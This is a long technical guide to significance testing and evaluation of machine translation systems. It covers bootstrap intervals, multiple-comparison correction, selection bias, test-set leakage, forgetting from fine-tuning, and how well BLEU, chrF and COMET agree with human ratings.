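A strict significance level also requires enough resamples. With its default of 1,000 resamples, the paired bootstrap in sacreBLEU cannot return a p-value below about 0.001, so with more than 50 comparisons no result could be significant after Bonferroni correction. Because that bootstrap is in effect one-sided for large gaps, its threshold should be halved, which lowers the limit to 25 comparisons. Approximate randomisation, which uses 10,000 trials by default, allows up to 500.

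Riezler and Maxwell tested five supposedly equal variants at the 0.015 level, which gives about a 7% chance of at least one false finding. At the Bonferroni level of 0.01, the two tests would have agreed, because even the lowest bootstrap p-value, 0.013, was above that level.

Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *NLPStatTest*, compared all 120 pairs of the 16 Chinese-English systems from WMT 2017, using the Bonferroni correction. The pattern of significant differences was similar to the one the organisers found using human ratings. The *NLPStatTest* comparison used BLEU scores for groups of 15 sentences rather than a score pooled over the whole test set, so its results may differ from those of a paired bootstrap.

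### Stricter levels and selective reporting

Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues (2014), in *What's in a p-value in NLP?*, ask what share of significant findings in language processing are true. The answer depends on how many of the ideas that researchers try are real improvements. If *R* is the ratio of real improvements to failures among those ideas, and α is the significance level, then

$$\text{share of significant findings that are true} = \frac{\text{power} \times R}{\text{power} \times R + \alpha}$$

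They estimate *R* at 0.1 and power at 50%. A level of 0.05 then gives a share of 50%, a level of 0.01 gives 83%, and a level of 0.0025 gives 95%. They therefore propose 0.0025 as the cut-off, which is also the Bonferroni level for 20 comparisons.

They concede that these inputs are somewhat arbitrary and that the result is sensitive to them. If half of a team's variants are real improvements, *R* is 1 and 91% of the findings significant at the 0.05 level would be true. Power can be much lower than 50% on a small test set. With 300 sentences, the power to detect a true gap of 1 point between clearly different systems was about 26%. At that power and an *R* of 0.1, only about a third of the significant findings would be true.

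Researchers can also choose among metrics, subsets and sample sizes after seeing the results. Søgaard and colleagues simulated this with pairs of samples from the same distribution, so every significant difference was false. At the 5% level, choosing freely between two metrics raised the rate of false findings to 10%, choosing between two random halves of the data raised it to 9.5%, and doing both raised it to 16.2%.

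They found the same effect when they compared two real part-of-speech taggers on ten data sets. The difference was significant on three data sets with the standard accuracy measure. It was significant on nine when they allowed any of three accuracy measures to count, and on eight when they kept the standard measure but allowed any limit on sentence length. A translation team can similarly choose whether BLEU counts differences in capitalization, or report a score for short sentences only.

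Researchers can also choose the size of the test set. On six of the ten data sets, a difference that was significant on part of the data stopped being significant when more data was added. A researcher who keeps adding sentences and testing until a result is significant will therefore produce false findings. If a team tests after each of five equal batches of sentences and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding when the models are equally good is about 14%, instead of the usual 5%. Fixing the number of sentences in advance avoids the problem.

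### Why the best variant looks too good

Suppose a team scores a baseline and five variants on the same 300 sentences, all six models are equally good, and the standard error of the difference between any two scores is 0.7 BLEU points. The highest-scoring variant will usually still score higher than the baseline, because the team picked it for its high score.

A simple model gives the average size of this illusory gain. Each measured score is the true score plus two errors. One comes from the difficulty of the test set and affects all six models equally, so it cancels when two scores are subtracted. The other is specific to each model and has a standard deviation σ. If the model-specific errors are independent, the gap between two models has a standard error of √2 × σ. That standard error is 0.7 points, so σ is 0.7/√2, or about 0.495 points.

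The largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution averages *e*ₖ, which is 1.163 for *k* = 5. The highest-scoring variant's error therefore averages 1.163 × 0.495, or 0.58 points. The baseline's individual error averages zero because it was not selected for its score. So the highest-scoring of five equal variants appears to gain about 0.6 points over the baseline on average.

| Number of equal variants | Average apparent gain of the best one, 300 sentences | Same, 1,200 sentences |
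|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The calculation uses the standard error of the difference between two variants, which may be smaller than that of the difference between a variant and the baseline. If the five variants are so similar that this standard error is only 0.4 points, the apparent gain of the best one falls to 0.33 points.

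An ordinary paired confidence interval does not correct for picking the best of several variants. If five variants are all equal to the baseline, the 95% interval for the highest-scoring one's improvement lies entirely above zero in about 9% of cases, compared with 2.5% for a variant chosen in advance.

On a new test set, every model's score has a new individual error. The winner's lead on the old test set was due to chance, so its expected gain over the baseline on the new one is its true gain, which here is zero.

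Real variants differ in quality, so only part of the winner's measured gain disappears. Suppose the true scores of the five variants have a standard deviation of 0.5 points around the baseline's score. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.495²), or 0.70, and the best variant leads the baseline by 0.82 points on average. True differences account for 0.25/0.495, or about half, of the variance, so the winner's true gain averages 0.41 points. The team should expect the gain to halve on new sentences, even though it chose a better model.

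### Development sets and test sets

A team can avoid selection bias by choosing a variant on one set of sentences and reporting results on another. It scores all its variants on a development set, picks one, and then scores that variant and the baseline once on a test set that played no part in the choice. The test set result is a single comparison, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The team should not report the development set gain as an estimate of the improvement.

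A team with 600 held-out sentences could use 300 to choose a variant and the other 300 to report its gain, which would have a standard error of 0.7 points. Using all 600 for both would lower the standard error to 0.49, but with five equally good variants the reported gain would be about 0.41 points too high on average.

Researchers often pick the wrong variant when the development set is small. If one of five variants is truly half a BLEU point better than the other four, a development set of 300 sentences ranks it highest only about half the time. Even when another variant is chosen, the final comparison estimates that variant's own gain without bias.

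Choosing among the saved checkpoints of one training run by BLEU is also selection, as is adjusting the prompt, the length penalty or the data mix after looking at the test score. A test set that has influenced such a decision has become a development set, and the next model should be tested on new sentences. Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2026) keep 1,000 sentence pairs per domain of *EnSiTa*, a dataset for translation between English, Sinhala and Tamil, hidden for a future competition. A team can do the same on a smaller scale by setting aside several test sets of a few hundred sentences each and using a new one for each release.

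### The same models on other text

An untouched test set removes the selection bias, but its result still applies only to text of the same kind. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how well significance on one test set predicts the winner on other text, using English parsers (which analyse the grammar of sentences) trained on resampled versions of the same training data. O'Connor's lecture slides *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)* (2018) reproduce the experiment.

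They first treated the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of 24,000 English sentences, as the whole population and drew test sets of 1,600 sentences from it, so both contained the same kind of text. In 942 comparisons the p-value was between 0.04 and 0.06, and in 869 of them (92%) the parser that scored higher on the small set also scored higher on the whole corpus.

They then compared pairs of parsers on section 23 of a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* articles, and checked whether the winner of each pair also won on two other sections of the same corpus and on the Brown corpus.

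| p-value on section 23 | Same winner on Brown | Same winner on section 24 | Same winner on section 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04–0.08 | 48% | 74% | 83% |
| 0.02–0.04 | 51% | 78% | 87% |
| 0.01–0.02 | 54% | 92% | 88% |
| 0.005–0.01 | 56% | 85% | 92% |
| 0.0025–0.005 | 60% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.00125–0.0025 | 73% | 95% | 97% |

In a study of parsers, a p-value near 0.05 on newspaper text predicted the winner on the Brown corpus no better than a coin toss. The researchers concluded that a reasonable prediction required a p-value below 0.00125. The figures would differ for translation systems, but in both cases a small difference on one kind of text can come from a few constructions or terms that are common there and rare elsewhere. More sentences of the same kind would lower the p-value without making the sample more varied.

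#### Fine-tuned models that lose elsewhere

Fine-tuning makes the problem worse because it shifts a model toward one kind of text. Ranathunga and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB-600M, a multilingual translation model, on up to 25,000 sentence pairs from each of several domains. They scored the translations with chrF++, which counts matching character sequences and words. The first 1,000 pairs raised the score on the same domain by 4.6 points on average, and using 25,000 added another 3.9.

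Scores on FLORES+, a general test set that no model had trained on, changed differently. The table shows the average change across all six translation directions when the training data grew from 1,000 to 25,000 pairs.

| Training domain | Change on FLORES+ (chrF++ points) |
|---|---|
| Bible | −7.2 |
| Government | −2.1 |
| News | +0.1 |
| Film subtitles | +0.2 |
| Wikipedia | +0.2 |
| Open web | +0.8 |

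The losses were larger for domains whose vocabulary differed more from that of the others (rank correlation −0.71 over eight domains). A team that tested its Bible model only on Bible verses would have seen steady improvement.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the base model. Gemma-1B, a small language model that could hardly translate these languages before fine-tuning, gained between 2.5 and 22.5 points on FLORES+ whatever the training domain. Ranathunga and colleagues conclude that forgetting affects models that already translate well, while a model that is still learning to translate benefits from any parallel text. The test therefore needs the untouched base model as a baseline, as well as the previous fine-tuned version.

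Even fine-tuning on suitable text can hurt a strong base model. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a slight but statistically significant drop in performance in translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English after fine-tuning on a limited number of examples. The paper suggests that the model already translated well into English and lost some refinement.

However, a model can score lower on a general test set without being worse. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, models trained on natural, high-quality Jinghpaw translations did poorly on FLORES+ but gained substantially on a new test set of more relevant text. Jinghpaw is a language of northern Myanmar. A native speaker checked the first 50 Jinghpaw references in FLORES+, found only one to be correct, and rated 13 as having critical errors. When two test sets give conflicting results, the evaluation should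 include reading some of the references.

#### Languages outside the training data

Fine-tuning a multilingual model can also change its scores on language pairs outside the fine-tuning data. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned several models on some languages and tested them on others. Most models lost little after training on 117,000 sentence pairs, but after training on 54 million, models built only for translation fell to nearly 0 BLEU on some of the other language pairs. Smaller models lost more than larger ones, and fine-tuning with LoRA gave no clear protection.

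The changes can also be gains. *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation* (2025) measured how often a language model answered in the wrong language. Fine-tuning lowered the rate from 44% to 13% on language pairs that the fine-tuning data partly covered, and from 65% to 31% on pairs that the data did not cover. The direction of the change is hard to predict, so a team has to test each language pair that its users need.

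Some losses from fine-tuning do not show up in BLEU on any test set. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) found that standard fine-tuning of a model with 1 billion parameters lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 6.3 to 8.1 points. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) found that language models' useful translation abilities got worse as the fine-tuning data grew, while general translation quality kept improving. Abilities that users rely on, such as producing a formal or informal translation on request, need a separate test.

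### Test sentences in the training data

Developers train language models on text from the internet, where public test sets are also available. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, searched a training mixture made from public sources for sentences from several test sets. They counted a test example as present when a match covered more than 70% of its source or its reference, and found around 10% of the examples in the mixture.

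They removed those examples, trained clean models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and then added test sentences from WMT 2023 to the training data. Training on source sentences together with their reference translations raised the larger model's BLEU score on that test set by up to 30 points and the smaller model's by at most about 9. Adding only the sources or only the references had small and inconsistent effects.

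The models had not learned to translate better. On the clean WMT 2024 test sets, the gains were up to 26 points smaller. Sentences that appeared late in training also affected the final score more than earlier ones. Fine-tuning comes last, so test sentences probably do the most damage when they leak into the fine-tuning data.

Leakage can spread to language pairs that the training data did not contain. FLORES has the same sentences in every language, so a model that has memorised the Tamil references can reproduce them from any source language. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, studied Bloomz, which was trained on FLORES. It scored between 40 and 90 BLEU into eight languages, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. It scored close to zero on two other test sets for translation from English into those three languages.

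They also fine-tuned a Llama model on FLORES, using only language pairs that included English, until it had memorised much of the text. BLEU rose for most of the other pairs, by up to 16 points, while COMET scores fell for almost all of them.

A significance test cannot detect that test data leaked into training. A model trained on the leaked data does better on many sentences throughout the test set, so it scores higher in nearly every resample and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Leaks can also make fine-tuning look harmful. If the base model has memorised a public test set and fine-tuning overwrites part of that memory, the score may fall even though translations of new text are no worse.

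A test set published in 2025 cannot have been in the training data of a model from 2024 but may be in that of a model from 2026, which would bias a comparison towards the newer model. Tan and colleagues propose replacing the names of people and places in the source text to expose memorisation. Replacing all the names lowered Bloomz's score by 10 to 20 points, but it also lowered the uncontaminated Llama model's score by about 10, so the method gives only a rough indication. Scoring both models on text written and translated after the newer one was trained is a more reliable check. Before fine-tuning a model, a team can also search the fine-tuning data for long word sequences that appear in the test set.

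### Comparing a new model with an old one months later

A team that keeps only a score such as "31.2 BLEU" cannot make a paired comparison later. It also should not subtract that score from a new model's, because the tokeniser, program version or references may have changed.

At the time of the first evaluation, the team should store these items:

- the sources, references and document names of each test set
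- the model's output for every sentence, as plain text
- the ten BLEU counts for every sentence, with the sacreBLEU signature
- the model itself, the prompt and the decoding settings
- a list of the data used for training and fine-tuning, with dates

Saved system outputs are more useful than saved n-gram counts, because the scoring program can recompute the counts from the outputs if its version changes. Keeping the model also lets the team test it on new sentences later. Access through an online service is a weak substitute, because the provider can change or withdraw the model.

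When the new model is ready, the comparison has these steps:

1. Choose the new model on development data. Do not open the test sets before this choice is final.
2. Check the test sets for overlap with the new model's training data, and add at least one set that is newer than both models.
3. Translate any new sentences with both models. For old sentences, reuse the old model's stored output.
4. Score both outputs on every set in one run of the same version of sacreBLEU.
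5. Compute a paired interval for the gap on each set, and one for the average gap over all sets.
6. Compare the lower end of each interval with a margin for the largest acceptable loss, which the team has fixed in advance.

The script for the gap extends to several test sets. It assumes one reference file and two output files for each set, and resamples sentences within each set:

```python
sets = ["news", "support", "health"]
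rng = np.random.default_rng(12345)
gaps = {}

for name in sets:
    refs = read(f"{name}.ref")
    old = counts(read(f"{name}.old"), refs)
    new = counts(read(f"{name}.new"), refs)
    n = len(refs)
    gaps[name] = []
    for _ in range(10_000):
        drawn = rng.integers(0, n, n)
        gaps[name].append(bleu(new[drawn]) - bleu(old[drawn]))
    print(name, np.percentile(gaps[name], [2.5, 97.5]))

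average = np.mean([gaps[name] for name in sets], axis=0)
print("average", np.percentile(average, [2.5, 97.5]))
```

Averaging the BLEU gaps from separate test sets is safer than joining the sets into one file. In a joined file, length errors in different kinds of text can cancel out, and the set with the longest sentences has too much influence. If users send mostly support requests, the average can give the support-request set more weight.

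The next table shows an invented result for three sets of 300 sentences, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

| Test set | Gap (new minus old) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| News | +1.6 | 0.2 to 3.0 |
| Support requests | +1.1 | −0.3 to 2.5 |
| Health leaflets | −0.9 | −2.3 to 0.5 |
| Average | +0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |

The average has a standard error of only 0.4 points, because the three sets together contain three times as many sentences as one. If the team accepts a loss of at most 1 point on any set, the new model passes on news and support requests but not on health leaflets, where the loss could be as large as 2.3 points. The team could keep the old model for health text, or translate more health leaflets and test again on those.

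Evaluators who require the new model to pass on every test set don't need a Bonferroni correction, because one lucky set is not enough to pass. They do need larger sets, because if each of three sets has an 80% chance of confirming that two equal models are within the margin, all three will do so only about half the time. Evaluators do need a correction if they claim that the new model is better on at least one set.

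Søgaard and colleagues recommend testing claims about text in general across data sets, with one result per set. The usual choice is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which requires at least six data sets or, when comparing training runs, six pairs of runs.

The team should also keep one early model as a fixed reference and score it at every release. If each update may score up to half a point below its predecessor, four updates could lose 2 points in total without failing any check. A team could also report progress that never happened. If it picked the best of five equally good variants at each of five releases, using a new test set each time, the apparent gains would add up to about 2.9 points. Scoring the first and latest models on the same new sentences would reveal both errors.

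## Whether a reliable BLEU gap means a better translation

If a confidence interval for a BLEU gap excludes zero, the gap would probably recur on new sentences of the same kind. Readers may still not prefer the higher-scoring translations, because a system can raise its BLEU score by matching the reference wording more often without translating better. Graham and colleagues found in an experiment that significance tests on BLEU often led to different conclusions from human ratings. Larger collections of ratings show that agreement between BLEU and human ratings depends on the size of the gap and the kind of systems.

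### How often BLEU agrees with human judges

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, used 2.3 million ratings that Microsoft had collected for 4,380 translation systems over almost three years. Each evaluation compared two to four systems on about 500 sentences. Paid bilingual annotators compared every translation with the source text and rated it from 0 to 100. They did not see a reference translation, so its wording could not influence them.

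The evaluations produced 3,344 pairs of systems. The researchers computed each metric's accuracy, the share of pairs in which the system with the higher metric score also had the higher average human rating. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Metric | All pairs | Pairs with a significant difference in human ratings | Pairs with a significant gap in the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 83.4% |
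| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 85.4% |
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 95.1% |

The last column includes only system pairs whose gap was significant under a paired bootstrap test. Excluding the other pairs raises BLEU's accuracy from 75% to 83%, because many of their gaps were mostly chance. About one in six significant BLEU gaps still favored the system with the lower human rating, compared with one in twenty for COMET.

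Noise in the ratings explains some of these mismatches, but it cannot explain most of the clearest ones. In 203 pairs, the annotators rated one system significantly higher while BLEU favored the other. The median BLEU gap in those pairs was 1.3 points, about the same as in the constructed 300-sentence example.

BLEU also misses differences that people notice. Among the pairs without a significant BLEU gap, 27% had a significant difference in human ratings, compared with 17% for COMET.

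BLEU's agreement with human judgment varies with the language and the kind of text. BLEU favored the same system as human raters in all 57 English-Polish system pairs with a significant difference in human ratings, but in only 64.5% of the 62 such English-French pairs. On transcripts of parliamentary discussions, its accuracy was 61.5%, against 93.6% for COMET. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that metrics based on matching text work poorly on hesitant, broken speech when the reference is fluent.

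### How large a gap has to be

In 2024, Kocmi and colleagues extended the collection to 6,530 pairs and measured how accuracy changes with the size of the gap. For each gap size, they computed accuracy over the 300 pairs with the closest gaps, then fitted a smooth curve through the results. The table gives the gap required on each metric for a given accuracy, with COMET scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

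| Estimated accuracy | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 75% | 1.79 | 1.28 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 |
| 85% | 3.35 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.94 |

The BLEU column closely follows the formula

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{88.5\%}{1 + e^{-0.96\,g}}$$

where *g* is the gap in BLEU points. The constants come from fitting their type of curve to the thresholds in the table. The formula should not be used for very small gaps, where it falls below 50%. For large gaps it levels off at about 88%, so even a huge BLEU gap would favor the wrong system about one time in nine.

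The gap of 1.2 points in the constructed example corresponds to an accuracy of about 67%. Even 2.57 points, the upper end of its confidence interval, corresponds to only about 82%. Both figures are probably too high for a 300-sentence test set, because gaps on smaller sets contain more chance error. The test sets in the original collection averaged about 1,000 sentences.

Other studies agree that gaps of 1 or 2 points are weak evidence. According to Kocmi and colleagues, Lo, Knowles and Goutte concluded in 2023 that even a 2-point BLEU gap does not reliably correspond to a difference in human judgment. Their analysis did not penalize cases in which people preferred the system with the lower score.

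In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) compared bootstrap tests on BLEU with human ratings for 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT 2019.

| BLEU gap | Human ratings |
|---|---|
| Not significant | Significant difference in about half of the pairs |
| Significant, up to 3 points | No significant difference in more than half of the pairs |
| 3 to 5 points | Similar quality in about a quarter of the pairs |

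They concluded that a gap of 1 to 2 BLEU points, typical of published papers, reflects a true improvement only about half the time. This may be too pessimistic, because WMT typically collected 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system, and Wei and colleagues calculated that this is too few to reliably detect a true difference of 1 rating point.

### Versions of the same model

BLEU is more accurate for comparing related systems than unrelated ones. In the 2024 data of Kocmi and colleagues, a 2-point gap between a baseline and an improved version of it was accurate about 90% of the time. The same gap between unrelated systems was accurate about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Unrelated systems differ in style and word choice, which can change the number of matches without changing the quality. Kocmi and colleagues therefore advise never comparing unrelated systems with BLEU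 or chrF.

The 90% figure is not a reliable guide for a researcher comparing fine-tuned versions of one model. In the 2021 study, the BLEU difference had the right sign for 99.4% of 161 pairs of successive in-house models, the highest accuracy of any metric. For 246 pairs of an in-house model and an outside one, BLEU's accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 98.4% for COMET. Kocmi and colleagues point out that Microsoft's developers used BLEU to decide which new models to send to human judges. They rejected models with lower BLEU scores at that stage, so the data contain almost no cases in which a new model translated better but scored worse.

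They take this as indirect evidence that BLEU made the company discard better models. They also consider the alternative that models preselected by BLEU are easy for every metric to tell apart, since most metrics did well on these pairs. The 2024 collection extends the 2021 one, so the same selection may have raised its 90% figure.

A model fine-tuned on data from the same translators who wrote the test references can learn their habits of wording and punctuation. The resulting BLEU gain would recur on new sentences from those translators, but readers might see no improvement.

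### Metrics that disagree about the same outputs

Scoring the same files with a second metric often changes the conclusion. Marie and colleagues compared the two highest-scoring Japanese-English systems at WMT 2020.

| System | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| NiuTrans | 26.6 | 0.535 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 25.5 | 0.536 |

NiuTrans's BLEU lead over Tohoku-AIP-NTT was significant, but the chrF gap between them was not. A researcher who reported only BLEU with a bootstrap test would have concluded that NiuTrans was better, but the human evaluation ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first. For Chinese-English, Volctrans came fourth by BLEU, 0.3 points behind the leader, but first by chrF and in the human evaluation.

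BLEU and chrF usually agree closely, since both count matching text. In the WMT 2022 data, Marie found that they shared a best system in 20 of 21 translation directions. In 11 of the 21, the system with the highest COMET score was not among the best by BLEU or chrF. For Czech-Ukrainian, one system scored 3.6 BLEU points higher than another but 5.1 COMET points lower.

Punctuation alone can produce a large BLEU gap. When Marie standardised the punctuation of the German-French outputs, the system Online-A gained 4.9 BLEU points and overtook Online-W, whose score did not change. Online-A stayed about 10 COMET points behind Online-W. As with inconsistent tokenisation, a bootstrap test would not have shown that punctuation was the cause.

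#### Hausa and Fongbe

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) illustrates the limits of a large test set. Four language models translated 10,000 English sentences into each of the two West African languages. Three evaluators per language then rated 50 sentences from the three strongest models on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Hausa, BLEU | Hausa, human rating | Fongbe, BLEU | Fongbe, human rating |
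|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.91 | 4.19 | 2.51 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.50 | 4.46 | 1.29 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.52 | 3.37 | 4.66 | 2.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.23 | not rated | 0.68 | not rated |

Every BLEU gap between two models was significant (*p* < 0.001). For Hausa, however, evaluators preferred GPT-4o Mini, giving it 59% of the votes for best system and Claude 28%.

The two results do not contradict each other. Claude's lead of 0.41 BLEU points is reliable because the test set is large. But on the curve above, a gap of that size has an accuracy of about 53%, and it is even less informative here because the models are unrelated. The human result is also uncertain, since it rests on 50 sentences and three people. In Fongbe, Gemini's lead was larger and the evaluators also preferred its translations, although they rated even those as poor.

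The references were another weakness. They came from large collections of web text, and a check of 50 pairs found problems, especially in Fongbe. About a third of the text was religious, some was garbled or in the wrong language, and the average quality was 2.94 out of 5. A BLEU score against such references partly measures similarity to faulty translations, and adding more sentences of the same quality would not fix this.

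Adjovi and colleagues also recommend at least 2,500 sentences for stable rankings, because their results with 1,000 were misleading. Claude scored only 2.84 on 1,000 Hausa sentences. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a drop of 12 points, since the standard error of a single score on 1,000 sentences is usually well under 1 point. A fault in that run, such as misaligned lines or failed requests, is more plausible, and a larger test set would not prevent it.

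### Stronger systems and newer metrics

BLEU's accuracy has fallen as translation systems have improved. In 2024 data from Kocmi and colleagues, it was 73.9% for systems evaluated from 2019 to 2021 and 61.3% for those from 2022 and 2023. Over the same periods, the accuracy of CometKiwi, which needs no reference translation, fell from 84.3% to 74.5%. Possible reasons for these declines include smaller differences between systems, more varied test sets and a change in the rating method. Almost none of the systems were large language models, so the accuracy thresholds may not apply to such models.

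*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared metrics with expert ratings of language models' translations of Galen, an ancient Greek medical writer. The correlation between BLEU and the ratings was −0.08 for a text where nearly all the translations were good, and 0.42 for one where they ranged from excellent to very bad. Metrics can therefore separate good translations from bad ones without being able to rank the good ones, which is what most comparisons of fine-tuned models require.

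A few very bad systems can make a metric look reliable. Mathur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between BLEU and human scores for 22 English-German systems, but only 0.81 without the two outliers. For English-Kazakh, removing outliers lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.58.

The WMT results for 2025 were less favorable to neural metrics. The main translation task evaluated 60 systems, including language models, on deliberately difficult texts and used professional annotators (Kocmi and colleagues). *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used these ratings to test metrics on 14 language pairs with references.

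| Metric | Pairs of systems in the same order as human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted to judge translations | 84.9% |
| chrF | 78.3% |
| BLEU | 76.7% |
| COMET-22 | 70.1% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 51.5% |

BLEU did better than COMET-22, contrary to the earlier studies. Lavie and colleagues call for further analysis and list possible causes: the texts were hard and consisted of long paragraphs, there were fewer segments per language pair, and the languages were more varied.

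This is partly because some translation systems optimise for neural metrics, which raises their scores more than their quality. When Lavie and colleagues used a selection of systems to allow for this, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 on a related measure of agreement, while BLEU stayed at 0.77. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns that developers may also have optimised for language-model judges, and that averaging several neural metrics helps only partly because their scores are highly correlated.

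The same problem can arise in fine-tuning. Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (*TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*, 2026) selected synthetic training data for African languages with three quality metrics. Compared with randomly chosen data, data chosen with MetricX improved the fine-tuned model's MetricX result by 13.3% but lowered its chrF++ score by 0.16%. They kept chrF++ and a version of BLEU in their evaluation because neither had influenced the choice of data. A team that filters its training data with COMET should likewise not measure the gain with COMET alone.

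### Intervals for COMET and similar metrics

COMET gives every sentence a score, and the system's score is the average. The usual formula for the standard error of an average therefore applies, and resampling is optional. If *d*ᵢ is model B's score on sentence *i* minus model A's, the gap is the average of these differences, and a 95% interval is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where *s*_d is the standard deviation of the differences. This corresponds to a paired *t*-test, which Mathur and colleagues used for metrics of this kind. With one sentence score per line in each file, the calculation is short:

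```python
a = np.loadtxt("cometA.txt")
b = np.loadtxt("cometB.txt")
d = b - a
half_width = 1.96 * d.std(ddof=1) / np.sqrt(len(d))
print("Gap:", d.mean())
print("95% interval:", d.mean() - half_width, d.mean() + half_width)
```

COMET also includes a command, comet-compare, that runs a significance test. If the test set has several sentences per document, the bootstrap over documents works here too, using the average of *d* over the drawn sentences instead of the BLEU gap. None of this accounts for variation between training runs.

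This formula does not apply to BLEU. Lavie and colleagues average sentence scores for BLEU too, to save computing time, but note that this is technically incorrect.

#### Why power differs between metrics

The ratio of the gap to its standard error determines power, and it differs between metrics even on the same outputs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that model B's COMET score in the constructed example is 0.8 points higher than model A's, and the sentence differences have a standard deviation of 6 points.

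| | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard error, 300 sentences | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 95% interval | −0.17 to 2.57 | 0.12 to 1.48 |
| Power at 300 sentences, if the true gap is this large | 40% | 64% |
| Sentences needed for 80% power | about 800 | about 440 |

A smaller COMET gap can be significant when a larger BLEU gap is not. COMET can have more statistical power because it gives partial credit for synonyms and paraphrases, while BLEU depends heavily on a few 4-gram matches. Marie found a cluster of English-Russian systems with no significant BLEU gaps, almost all of which differed significantly on COMET. However, this is not a general rule, as Marie saw no clear pattern across the other translation directions.

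More statistical power is useful only if the metric measures translation quality. On 2,500 Fongbe sentences, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest COMET score of the four models Adjovi and colleagues studied, but its BLEU score was 0.53. The language model inside COMET had no Fongbe in its training data. Testing on more sentences would make this wrong COMET result more statistically significant.

### The case for keeping BLEU

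BLEU takes very little compute, and anyone with the same outputs, references and settings gets the same number. Scores from a language-model judge such as GPT-4.1 are not reproducible in this way, and Kocmi and colleagues left such judges out of their study for that reason. BLEU also works for languages that neural metrics do not cover, and a researcher can trace a surprising score to particular n-grams.

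BLEU's scale is also easier to interpret than COMET's. In Marie's evaluation, COMET scores ranged from −152.7 to 104.9 with one version of the metric and never exceeded 15.9 with four others, so a single COMET score means little. A very low BLEU score at least shows that the output shares almost no wording with the reference, perhaps because it is in the wrong language.

Most of these arguments support chrF equally well. It takes as little compute as BLEU, is just as repeatable, does not depend on a tokeniser, and was slightly more accurate in the 2021, 2024 and 2025 comparisons. Kocmi and colleagues also reviewed the annual WMT metric evaluations and found no year in which BLEU correlated better with human judgment than chrF did.

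The remaining reason to use BLEU is comparability with older work. This is probably why almost 99% of the 769 papers surveyed by Marie and colleagues used it, although researchers had proposed at least 108 metrics meant to improve on it in the same decade. But scores copied from older papers are often not comparable, and a researcher who has the old outputs can rescore them with any metric.

For two versions of one model, BLEU is acceptable as one of several metrics. The main one should be a neural metric that covers the target language and was not used in training or data selection, with chrF as a check. Agreement between the metrics is reassuring but not conclusive. Mathur and colleagues tested five metrics and found that more than half of the wrong decisions made with any one of them were also made with the other four.

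### Asking readers directly

A small human comparison can test whether a reliable BLEU gap reflects better translation. The researcher takes a random sample of sentences that the two models translated differently, since identical translations don't show which model is better. A bilingual reader then picks the better version of each sentence, with the order shuffled and the models' identities hidden. Lavie and colleagues report that the WMT25 organisers, for a similar reason, spent their annotation budget on the half of the inputs that the systems translated most diversely.

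If the models are equally good, readers should choose each one's translation about half the time. With 100 sentences and no ties, one model has to win at least 61 for significance at the 5% level. If readers truly prefer one model in 60% of cases, about 200 sentences give 80% power. Sentences from one document should not make up much of the sample, and two or three readers are better than one, because a single reader may favor a particular style.
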